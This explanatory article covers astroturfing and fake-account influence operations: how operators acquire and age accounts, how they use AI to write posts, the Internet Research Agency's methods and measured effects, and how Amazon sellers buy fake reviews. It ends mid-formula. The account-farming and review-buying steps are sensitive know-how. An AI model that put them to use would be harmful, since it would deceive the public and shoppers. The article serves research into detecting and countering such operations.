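# AI-Assisted Astroturfing and Coordinated Fake Accounts on Social Platforms

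## What astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour are

Astroturfing is the practice of hiding who is behind a message so that it looks like the opinion of many independent people. A company, political party or government pays for or directs the message, but it appears to come from ordinary customers or voters. Before the internet, lobbyists did this with form letters, front groups and hired crowds. On social platforms, astroturfing usually works through fake accounts, which cost little to open and replace.

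The word "astroturfing" comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and is a joke on "grassroots". The usual story credits Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, who in 1985 received a mass of letters against a measure that hurt an industry. He reportedly called the letters "generated mail" and said, "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf." *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the term, says the letters opposed a higher tax on alcohol, while other versions name the insurance industry. The review leaves open whether the story is true. It also raises the question, which the story does not settle, of whether the lobby wrote and posted the letters itself or real citizens signed letters it had drafted.

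Scholars still disagree about that second case. Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles that mention astroturfing, but only 41 devoted solely to it, and those 41 do not share a definition. Some writers confine the word to politics, and others include fake product reviews. Some also count secret funding of a genuine citizens' movement. From this literature, the review derives two features: the author's identity is hidden, and the message exaggerates its origin among the public. Astroturfing does not depend on whether the message is true, so an organisation that poses as a private individual is astroturfing even if everything it posts is accurate, while a politician who publishes a falsehood under their own name is not.

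### The platforms' rule

Platforms need a narrower definition that their staff can enforce. In 2018 Facebook, now part of Meta, began removing networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", a term now generally used for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the company had taken down more than 50 such networks in a year.

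The wording has since changed. Meta's published rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, first defines a broad offence in which the same people control a network of fake accounts, pages or groups and use it to deceive Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement of other rules. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the more serious form, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has removed that condition, apparently as part of the simplification announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Read literally, the rule now covers commercial networks, such as one selling skin cream, as well as political ones.

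The rule applies whatever the content or ideology. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first half of 2026 describes a Russian-run network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy to American readers. Meta removed the network because the people behind the accounts were lying about who they were. Someone who spreads an invented story under their own name doesn't break this rule, though they may break another.

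Several other activities look like astroturfing or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, offer a way to tell them apart by looking separately at distortion in the content, in the actors and in how the actors coordinate, and then at whether anyone has disclosed the distortion. Open campaigning is coordinated, often tightly, but the campaigners admit to it. A crowd that reacts to the same news within minutes can look coordinated when nobody has organised it. A parody account has a false identity that its readers can recognise as false. Anonymity alone does not make an account inauthentic, since a dissident who conceals their name under a dictatorship is not pretending to be someone else.

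A lone sockpuppet, meaning one person with a second, false identity, is closer to the boundary. A novelist who praises their own book under another name deceives readers about who is speaking, but there is no network. Spam differs in purpose, since spammers post in bulk to get clicks or money and seldom care whether readers believe the accounts are sincere. But spammers also use many fake accounts, so the boundary is unclear. *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020) acknowledged grey areas and a class of deceptive networks that fall short of the more serious offence. Under the present rule, the difference depends on whether the deception is "particularly sophisticated", which Meta judges using data that outsiders mostly cannot see.

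Astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour overlap but are not the same. A real person who secretly takes payment to praise a product is astroturfing, even under their own name. A set of fake local news pages may break Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour without imitating ordinary citizens.

### The parts of an operation

An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome. Most have a similar structure, with a sponsor at the top who wants to spread an opinion or sell a product without being identified. Sponsors often hire contractors, which puts some distance between the sponsor and the posts. Meta traced one 2026 network to Israel and judged that it served several separate clients. Another, in France and Spain, relied on freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals.

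The operators work below the sponsor and may be salaried staff in an office (a troll farm) or scattered freelancers. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases, the first of which is acquiring assets such as internet addresses, email accounts, phone numbers for verification, and the social media accounts themselves. Many earlier models started with the study of the target, but Nimmo and Hutchins point out that an operator has to get online first.

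The operators then turn accounts into personas, which are invented identities with a name, a face, a biography and a posting history. A careful operator gives the same persona accounts on several sites, so that a suspicious reader who looks it up on LinkedIn finds it there too. Investigators call this backstopping.

A small group of accounts writes the posts, runs the pages or poses as a news outlet, and a larger group of amplifier accounts likes, shares and replies. In the Israeli network, Pages and Instagram accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, while clusters of cruder automated accounts commented on their posts. Amplifiers can make people think that others agree with a post, and their activity may lead the platform's ranking system to show it more widely. Neither effect is guaranteed. Nimmo and Hutchins describe networks in which fake accounts share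 a post only to their own timelines, which no real person follows, so the share count rises but the post gains no new readers.

Finally, account farms supply replacements. They open accounts in bulk and leave them to age, because an account that is a few years old attracts less suspicion than a new one. In 2026 Meta disabled about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, and concluded that somebody was probably stockpiling them to have aged accounts ready. Meta classified the case as fraud, and nobody has shown that the accounts were meant for political work. But account farms serve political operators as well as fraudsters, and some of the fake profiles in the French and Spanish network also appear to have come from them.

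The reserve stock of dormant accounts largely explains why operations last. In a takedown, a platform removes a whole network at once. The operators lose their accounts, followers and posting history, but keep their sponsor, budget, staff and knowledge of what worked. Dormant accounts are hard to find in advance because they show none of the behaviour that detection systems look for. So the operators draw on their stock and continue under the same names and pictures. When one network lost a persona on Twitter, its operators took over an existing account, gave it the old name and photograph, and posted, "This is my new account."

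Websites are just as replaceable. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates European media and that Meta first reported on in 2022, created hundreds of new domains after Meta blocked its first fake news sites. Its activity on Meta's platforms stopped for more than a month in January 2026, then resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Nimmo and Hutchins call this a daisy chain, in which the end of one operation runs into the beginning of the next. They suggest treating an operation as new only when it has changed most of its methods for acquiring and disguising accounts.

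Meta says that disruption "displaces threats" and rarely eliminates them, but that constant pressure makes the campaigns smaller and lower in quality. Meta is assessing its own work, but the claim is plausible because a rebuilt network has to find its audience again from nothing.

### What AI makes cheaper

Operators now use generative AI for nearly every part of this work that involves making something. All the coordinated networks in Meta's August 2026 report used it in some form, from generating profile photographs to automating the production of text, pictures and video. Operators first used it to generate faces. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now also write posts, translate them into the target's language and vary the replies so that amplifiers do not all repeat one sentence. The Israeli network's commenting accounts worked this way, through a direct software connection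 to an AI service.

AI also reduces the office work behind these campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to invent American and Chinese immigrant personas, write code that automated logging in to several platforms, tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets, and polish their work reports.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested eight AI personas on 180 topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for structured debate, and concluded that fully automated operations are already technically feasible on ordinary computers that the operator owns. A company such as OpenAI can ban a customer but cannot switch off a model running on someone else's machine. The test covered only short English replies in a single forum, so it is better evidence about writing posts than about running a network of accounts. According to the paper, the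 personas were also more consistent across topics than is wise for a covert account, and platforms could look for that consistency.

A model can write a program that fills in registration forms, but the operator still has to get phone numbers elsewhere. Nor can a model give a new account a history dating from 2021, and followers and attention have to be won or bought. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Meta still finds AI-assisted networks through behaviour, technical traces and the links between accounts. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study by the network-analysis firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall that researchers had expected AI to bring more sophisticated operations, but the gains they document are in speed and scale.

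By August 2026, Meta had not seen operators make extensive use of AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, but it expects defenders to lose their advantage at some point.

### The Breakout Scale

Almost anyone can now produce a great many posts, so a measure that ignores the number of posts is useful. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes one for investigators who have to judge an operation while it is still running. It starts at the insertion point, where the operators plant their content, and tracks each breakout, meaning each time real people carry the content into a new community.

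| Level | How far the content gets | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, silence within a couple of hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout on any | Fake accounts on Instagram in 2019 that drew some reactions from real users |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
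| 4 | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians who repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of hacked Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. Operations usually stay at level 3 only briefly, because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract reporters, and their coverage raises the operation to level 4 even if they are debunking the story.

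The scale measures potential impact. Nimmo gives level 6 to a pair of rival rallies that Russian operators organised in Houston in 2016, because one invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to the rally it advertised, and nobody was hurt. An investigator who had found the invitation beforehand would have been right to treat it as urgent, so the rating makes sense as a warning but much less as a record of what happened.

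*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but misses those that work by joining a community and building relationships in it. An account that spent a year making friends in one forum would be at level 1 no matter how many of them it persuaded. This gap becomes more serious as AI makes long, patient conversations easier to sustain.

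### Effort and impact

Most of what the public learns about fake accounts is evidence of effort, such as how many accounts a platform removed, how many posts they made, and how much the operators spent. These figures are easy to count and sound alarming. Evidence of impact shows that something changed for the audience. The weakest form is reach, which means that real people saw the content. Stronger evidence would show that those people changed an opinion, bought a product, or came to trust reviews and discussions less.

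An operation can collect many views and still have little influence. OpenAI (2025) followed up on an operation whose brand, Newstop Africa, had published some 50 videos on YouTube and 56 on TikTok with an AI newsreader. The YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. The brand's main account on X had 172 followers and had never received more than four retweets on a post. A year earlier, OpenAI had put the operation at level 3, largely because of apparent "information partnerships".

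Even honest reach figures are weak evidence of persuasion. They may include views and likes from the operation's own accounts, and they do not show how often the same person saw the material. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets the strictest standard, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison because they usually discover an operation halfway through and do not know what its sponsor wanted. Opinions on a war or an election also change for many other reasons at the same time. Nimmo considers it impractical to measure changes of opinion while an operation is live, so the scale tracks spread instead.

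Research that Alloing and colleagues review suggests that people become less trusting when they realise they have been astroturfed, so an operation that persuaded no one may still do harm once it is exposed. Some operators have tried to exploit this. In 2018, a Russian troll farm lost about a hundred Instagram accounts shortly before the US midterm elections. It then announced that those were a fraction of its network and that it had already decided the result. The claim was false and was ridiculed. Nimmo and Hutchins call the tactic perception hacking.

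## The Internet Research Agency, 2013–2018

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid hundreds of people to post on social media under false names. More is known about it than about any other troll farm of its time, because former staff talked to reporters, hackers leaked internal documents, American prosecutors charged the company, and the platforms handed over data on its accounts. Its staff wrote their posts themselves, years before language models could do it. The case therefore shows how many people and how much money it took to run fake accounts by hand. It is also one of the few influence operations for which researchers have tried to measure the effect on people's opinions.

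The Internet Research Agency registered with the Russian government in July 2013 and moved into an office at 55 Savushkina Street the following year. Its money came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman the press called "Putin's Chef" because of his many state catering contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, alleges that Prigozhin's companies disguised the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts. An indictment is not proof, but former employees gave reporters much the same account. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) concluded that the Russian government had tasked and supported the company, and called President Putin's denial false.

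### Shifts and quotas

By 2015 the agency had an estimated 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms while managers watched on closed-circuit television. Workers began the day by switching on a proxy service that hid where they were posting from. They received "technical tasks", each with a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts per shift. Documents that hackers leaked in 2014 set different targets: 50 comments a day on news articles, six Facebook accounts with at least three posts a day each, and ten Twitter accounts with 50 tweets a day between them. Each worker was supposed to have 500 Facebook subscribers by the end of the first month.

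Pay started at around 45,000 rubles a month (roughly $700) and rose to about 65,000 rubles ($1,000) in the English-language section, the most prestigious. The agency fined people who missed their quota or recycled old posts. One former employee said that staff in the Facebook department earned twice as much as others and had to pass a test of their English and knowledge of American politics to join.

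A department that the agency called the "translator project" ran its American work. The department existed by April 2014 and had more than 80 staff by July 2016. Two employees toured nine American states in June 2014 to gather intelligence, after telling the visa office that the trip was personal. In St Petersburg, staff worked in day and night shifts to match American time zones and used lists of American holidays to decide what to post. Reviewers checked whether posts read as if Americans had written them and whether they followed the agency's political line. In September 2016, one reviewer told the person running Secured Borders, an anti-immigration Facebook group, that it was "imperative to intensify criticizing Hillary Clinton".

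A former employee said the American section was forbidden to promote Russia or Putin because Americans don't normally talk about Russia. Its task was to turn Americans against their own government.

### Building personas

Most of the personas' posts were harmless. Army of Jesus, a Facebook page the agency ran for conservative Christians, regularly published devotional messages. On 1 November 2016, a week before the presidential election, it claimed that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional messages. The Senate committee calls such exceptions "payload content". Only about 7% of the agency's Facebook posts, 6% of its tweets and 18% of its Instagram posts named Clinton or Donald Trump, but those shares are weak evidence of the agency's intent, because the harmless posts served to build an audience for the others.

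Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University sorted 1,311 of the agency's Twitter accounts by what they did. The largest group, 617 accounts, posed as right-wing Americans, while about 230 posed as left-wing Americans and focused heavily on race. Another 54 imitated local news services under names such as @TodayPittsburgh and mostly linked to real articles. These news accounts posted about 10,500 tweets each, compared with about 1,100 for each right-wing persona. More than 100 accounts played hashtag word games, which were popular on Twitter at the time, and 122 spread a hoax about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys.

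The agency preferred community pages on Facebook and Instagram. Blacktivist covered police brutality, Heart of Texas promoted Texan secession, and United Muslims of America promoted religious freedom. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. Its staff argued both sides of many disputes, sometimes from the same computer. On 12 November 2016, four days after the election, the agency organised two rallies in New York, one supporting the president-elect and one opposing him.

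Some of the personas became well known. @TEN_GOP pretended to speak for the Republican Party in Tennessee and had over 150,000 followers, while the party's real account had 13,400. The party asked Twitter three times to remove the fake account, but it stayed up until August 2017. Jenn Abrams, a fictional American who posted about topics from segregation to political correctness, had over 80,000 Twitter followers and was cited by more than 40 journalists.

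### From a Facebook account to a rally in Florida

"Matt Skiber" was another of the agency's fake personas, and prosecutors could follow the account's messages almost day by day. Skiber claimed to belong to Being Patriotic, a conservative Facebook page that the agency also ran, with more than 216,000 followers. To open such accounts, staff rented servers in the United States, connected through them so that their traffic looked American, and signed up to the platforms with email addresses registered under false names.

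On 23 June 2016, according to the indictment, staff posing as Skiber offered a real American money "to print posters and get a megaphone" in return for recruiting people to a pro-Trump march in New York on 25 June. That same month, other staff posing as Americans talked to a Texas activist, who advised them to focus on "purple states" (those that neither party dominates) such as Florida.

On 2 August Skiber wrote to Florida for Trump, a Facebook account set up by real supporters, and proposed "a YUGE pro-Trump flash mob in every Florida town". Two days later the agency bought Facebook advertisements that reached over 59,000 users in Florida, more than 8,300 of whom clicked through to Being Patriotic. Skiber then asked somebody to find signs and a costume of Clinton in prison uniform. Through other false identities, the agency paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another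 to wear the costume. The Trump campaign's chair in one county suggested two more sites. On 18 August Florida for Trump gave Skiber the email address of a campaign official, and the agency wrote to the official under another name, listing thirteen "confirmed locations".

The rallies, called "Florida Goes Trump", took place on 20 August. The committee names Fort Lauderdale and Coral Springs as locations, and prosecutors also mention a rally in West Palm Beach, where the woman in the prison costume appeared. There may have been others. Someone in St Petersburg had used a Facebook account to induce strangers in the United States to build a cage, wear a costume and demonstrate.

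The Skiber persona had a real but limited effect. As far as the messages show, nearly everyone it approached already supported Trump. It changed what these people did on a Saturday in August, which is much easier than changing how they vote. Four days after the rallies, the agency updated an internal list, which Facebook could not delete, of more than 100 Americans its personas had contacted, with their political views and the tasks it had set them.

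Facebook identified at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted. About 62,500 users said they would attend one, though some may not have gone. The agency was also behind the rival Houston rallies that Nimmo put at level 6 of the Breakout Scale, one against Islam and one defending it, which cost it $200 in total. The two sides shouted at each other, and local television covered it live.

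### How many people it reached

The best-known figure is Facebook's estimate that 126 million Americans may have come into contact with the agency's pages between 2015 and 2017. The table gives the main figures from the platforms and the committee's advisers.

| Platform | Accounts or pages | Posts | Likes, shares, comments and similar | Company's estimate of audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81 pages in the committee's data | Over 60,000 | 76.5 million | Up to 126 million people over two years |
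| Instagram | 133 | Over 116,000 | 187 million | 20 million people |
| Twitter | Over 3,800 | Nearly 8.5 million, 57% of them in Russian | 72 million | 288 million views in ten weeks; 1.4 million people who interacted |

The agency reached most of its audience through free posts, though early press coverage concentrated on paid advertising. It spent about $100,000 on some 3,400 Facebook and Instagram advertisements over two years, and nobody saw about a quarter of them.

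The figures for people "reached" overstate influence. Facebook counted anyone who might have seen even one post over two years, so a person who scrolled past a single post counts the same as one who read Blacktivist every morning. The period also extends well past the election, and 56% of the advertisements' views came after the vote. Twitter counted views instead of people. The figures may also be too low. The committee's outside researchers doubted the figure of 20 million for Instagram, given how many likes and comments the accounts there drew, and Twitter kept finding more of the agency's accounts after publishing its figure of 288 million views.

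*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimate closer to Facebook's way of counting. About 21% of American adults, or 51 million people, used Twitter in 2016. Of the Twitter users surveyed, 63% had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed in the eight months before the election, which corresponds to roughly 32 million Americans. But in the last month of the campaign, the surveyed users had on average about four posts a day from the agency's accounts, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Even that average overstates typical exposure, since the median user had none.

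### Whether it changed opinions or votes

One of the agency's employees recalled opening a small bottle of champagne in St Petersburg when the 2016 US election result came in, and saying with colleagues, "We made America great." Staff had an incentive to claim credit for the result. Two groups of researchers have used survey data to look for evidence that the agency affected the election.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, once in October 2017 and again in November. They had designed the survey for another purpose, but Twitter gave them a list of 4,256 accounts belonging to the agency, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted, followed or otherwise come across one. They measured six things before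 and after:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- how unhappy they would be to work with its members or have one marry into the family
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- how many of those accounts leaned their own way

None of the six outcomes changed significantly among people who first interacted with an agency account between the two surveys. But there were only 44 of them, compared with 1,106 people who had never interacted with one. By a rough calculation, a comparison with so few people would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, and most political advertising has a much smaller effect. Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second test with older survey data, covering February 2016 to April 2018. It included 213 people who had interacted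 with the accounts, but only one outcome, the liberal-conservative scale. They again found no significant effect, even among people with three or more interactions.

They explain this by noting that the people most likely to come across the accounts were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics who mostly followed their own side, and that such people rarely change their minds. Even among these users, only about 0.1% of likes, mentions and retweets involved the agency's accounts. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (2022) treats the makeup of this audience as a weakness of the study, because if already polarised people select themselves into it, a comparison with everyone else is confounded. It also cites a working paper that found changes in the frequency and tone of users' tweets after the agency's accounts contacted them, though the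 working paper describes these as correlations.

Bail and colleagues could not say much about 2016, because they ran their main survey a year after the election, when Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts. Eady and colleagues could study 2016 directly because their 1,496 respondents answered questions in April of that year and again just before the election, and afterwards told the polling company YouGov how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter names, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion tweets posted over eight months by the accounts each person followed and search them for the agency's accounts.

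One per cent of respondents, about fifteen people in a sample of this size, accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured its preferred candidate. Most of the posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

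Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in ideology, opinions on eight election issues, or how far apart people thought the candidates were. A small study can miss a real effect, so they also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Compared with no exposure, the exposure people actually had was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

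The top of that interval is close to Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin, but the interval applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of adults. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump moves the margin by two votes, so if Twitter users vote at the same rate as everyone else, the interval allows for a change of about a third of a point in the margin. That would not have decided Wisconsin unless exposure was much heavier there than elsewhere, and Clinton also needed other states. The calculation is rough and the study is observational, so it supports only the conclusion that the Agency's activity on Twitter is unlikely to have decided the election. The researchers could see which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and such noise tends to make a real effect look smaller.

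### What the studies cannot rule out

Both studies cover only Twitter, where strong Republicans saw most of the posts. The agency's most popular work was on Instagram and Facebook, and much of it addressed Black Americans. In the weeks before the vote, the Instagram account Woke Blacks told its followers they would be better off not voting, and Blacktivist recommended Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate. Persuading people to stay at home may be easier than persuading them to change sides. Eady and colleagues included abstention and third-party votes in one of their measures and found no effect, but few people in their sample had heavy exposure, and most of those were on the political right. Nobody has tested whether the Instagram posts kept people from voting. Doing so now would be very hard because researchers would need to have asked people about their voting plans beforehand.

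The studies also leave out exposure through news coverage. When a newspaper quoted Jenn Abrams, a person the agency had invented, readers who had never opened Twitter saw her views presented as an example of public opinion. Surveys that look for the agency's posts in people's feeds cannot detect this. Comparing exposed users with unexposed ones cannot detect it either, because both groups read the news.

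Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign "may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful", and that the long argument over whether Russia decided the 2016 election may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. They did not test this, but it is plausible. If they are right, reporters and politicians who repeated the 126 million figure without explaining it helped the agency weaken trust in elections.

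After the 2016 election, the agency's activity rose by 238% on Instagram, 59% on Facebook and 52% on Twitter. Facebook first disclosed the agency's advertisements in September 2017, and an agency employee wrote to a relative that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues were busy covering their tracks. The platforms removed the known accounts that autumn, then introduced new rules and published archives of the posts. In September 2018, US prosecutors charged the agency's alleged chief accountant over interference in that year's midterm elections.

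### What it cost to do by hand

Prosecutors' figure of $1.25 million a month, often given as the agency's budget, is from September 2016 and covered all of "Project Lakhta". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 complaint against the project's accountant, the project also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and people in the European Union, so the figure is an upper limit on the budget for its American work.

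Counting only wages gives a lower estimate. Eighty people at $1,000 a month cost $80,000 a month, or $160,000 if all of them earned the Facebook department's double pay. Russian journalists estimated that the American section published more than 1,000 pieces of content a week in the summer of 2016, or roughly $20 to $40 in wages for each piece. If each worker ran between six and sixteen accounts, as the leaked targets imply, an account cost between $60 and $170 a month at the lower wage. These estimates rest on partial figures and leave out managers, rent, servers, advertising and the money for American activists, but they give the order of magnitude of the cost of a human-run persona.

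Language models directly reduce the wage bill. They write fluent English, so operators don't need to test applicants' language skills, and they don't recycle old posts to meet a quota. They are less help with the agency's other work, such as stealing Social Security numbers to open PayPal accounts or wiring money to a man with a flatbed truck. It is also not clear that labour costs held the agency back. It had 80 people on the American desk and millions of followers, but on Twitter, the one platform where researchers have checked, its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. An operator who can produce the same posts for a hundredth of the price has the same problem, unless the savings are spent on finding and talking to undecided people.

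## Paid promotion and fake reviews, 2006–2026

Companies were posing as customers years before the Internet Research Agency opened. Commercial astroturfing is easier to study than political trolling because star ratings and sales ranks are public, so researchers can track a product before, during and after its seller cheats.

In 2006 a couple named Jim and Laura drove a motorhome around the United States and wrote a blog, *Wal-Marting Across America*, about the Walmart stores they visited. They were real people, but Walmart was paying for the trip through its public relations firm, Edelman, and the blog presented them only as enthusiasts.

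In October 2013, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung NT$10 million (about $340,000) because people paid on its behalf had posed as ordinary forum users, praising Samsung phones and criticizing those of its Taiwanese rival HTC.

In September 2013, New York's attorney general announced the results of "Operation Clean Turf". Investigators had posed as the owner of a Brooklyn yogurt shop with bad reviews and asked marketing firms for help, and some of the firms offered to write fake positive reviews. Nineteen companies agreed to stop posting fake reviews and to pay more than $350,000 in total. Some had hired freelancers in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Eastern Europe at $1 to $10 a review.

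In the New York cases, a fake review cost roughly what its writer charged to type it. Amazon sellers eventually paid for something other than the writing.

### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

The best evidence on this market comes from He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, who sent research assistants into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Finding the groups was easy, since a search for "Amazon Review" brought them up. A typical deal goes like this:

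1. The seller posts a photograph of the product in the group with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp", meaning PayPal.
2. A member replies by private message. Sellers accept only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and a history of past reviews.
3. The seller sends search keywords instead of a link, so that Amazon's systems see a shopper who found the product through an ordinary search.
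4. The reviewer buys the product with their own money. Amazon therefore labels the review "Verified Purchase".
5. The reviewer posts five stars, preferably with a long text and photographs.
6. The seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products the seller adds a commission, on average $6.24.

On an average day between March and October 2020, researchers found about 23 Facebook groups soliciting fake reviews. Each had some 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day, or about 13,000 requests across all the groups, though many must have been repeats for the same product. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

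The assistants picked about 1,500 products from the groups, roughly at random, and the researchers tracked them on Amazon alongside competing products. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand. When sellers first asked for reviews, the products already averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than their competitors, and had a median of 45 reviews. Some of those good ratings may have come from earlier campaigns that the researchers missed. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on sale.

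### Ratings and sales during and after a campaign

Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, although a few long ones pulled the average up to 23 days. During a campaign, the weekly average of new ratings rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from around 16 units to roughly 20, including the reviewers' own purchases. The products also climbed in Amazon's search results.

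These changes do not prove that the reviews caused the sales, because sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. In March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and some sellers who were recruiting reviewers then lost the reviews they had paid for, although they had advertised and priced like the others. In an early draft of the study, He and colleagues compared 46 of these sellers' products with 805 others. The products that kept their reviews improved their sales rank by about 24% relative to those that lost them. With only 46 products in the comparison group, the estimate is imprecise, and judging by its standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. This is still much better evidence of an effect than anyone has for the Internet Research Agency.

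Most of the gains from recruiting reviewers were temporary. Ratings started falling about two weeks after recruitment began, and sales fell once a seller stopped recruiting. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and the average rating ended up lower than before the campaign. Only the improvement in search position lasted, for at least two months.

New products did worst after fake review campaigns. Among products listed for less than 60 days, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. This is evidence against an old economic argument that fake reviews help good new products overcome a "cold start", in which nobody buys a product because it has no reviews, and it gets no reviews because nobody buys it. If fake reviews only did that, they would be a kind of advertising that might even benefit shoppers, and the new products should have kept their high ratings.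 One-star reviews don't purely measure quality, since some buyers use them to lower an inflated average, but even those buyers got less than they had expected.

Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews posted for products in the Facebook groups, compared with 23% for products not seen there. The deletions seemed well targeted, because the deleted reviews had higher ratings, longer texts and more photographs than the ones left up, as paid reviews would. But deleted reviews stayed up for a median of 53 days and a mean of over 100, by which time most campaigns had long finished. The researchers also did not see Amazon ban sellers or lower their products in the search results. They suggest that lowering a product's search ranking when its reviews are deleted could make fake reviews unprofitable. This seems right, since search position was the one benefit that outlasted the campaign.

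Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied fake restaurant reviews on Yelp in their 2016 paper *Fake It Till You Make It*. They used the reviews that Yelp's own filter marks as suspicious, roughly 16% of the total, as a proxy for fake reviews. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, while chains, which depend less on Yelp, were less likely to have them. Restaurants facing new competition received more suspicious negative reviews, so some owners apparently attack rivals as well as praising themselves. Any mistakes in Yelp's filter would affect these findings, but the researchers got consistent results when they looked at businesses that Yelp had caught buying reviews in a sting.

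### What shoppers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used an experiment to measure how much worse off deceived shoppers are, which sales figures cannot show. A nationally representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom was asked to shop on a site that looked like Amazon. Each participant chose among five products, one better than the rest and one worse. Some participants saw fake positive reviews for the worst product, and some of those first received a short lesson on how to spot fakes.

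Fake reviews made people more likely to choose the inferior product, at an estimated loss of about 12 cents per dollar spent. The lesson cut that loss by 44%, to a little under 7 cents. People who already distrusted reviews lost less, and frequent online shoppers lost more, perhaps because they rely more on reviews.

The 12-cent figure applies to Akesson and colleagues' experiment, in which the fake reviews always favoured the worst of five products. On a real site, fake reviews may promote a middling product, and buyers can return a bad one, so the figure does not apply to all online shopping.

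*Misinformation and Mistrust* examines the effect of fake reviews on the whole Amazon marketplace. It combines data on products that buy reviews with a survey of how common shoppers think fake reviews are, and uses a demand model to simulate Amazon without them. In the simulations, fake reviews leave consumers worse off, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually hurt Amazon too. Consumers' losses come mostly from bad purchases and less from distrust of honest reviews.

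### Why accounts cost more than text

Some arithmetic shows what a seller is paying for. Take a product with 20 reviews averaging 3.8 stars. The stars add up to 20 × 3.8 = 76. Twelve five-star reviews add 60, so the product now has 136 stars over 32 reviews, an average of 4.25. In general, a product with N reviews averaging A stars needs

n = N × (T − A) / (5 − T)

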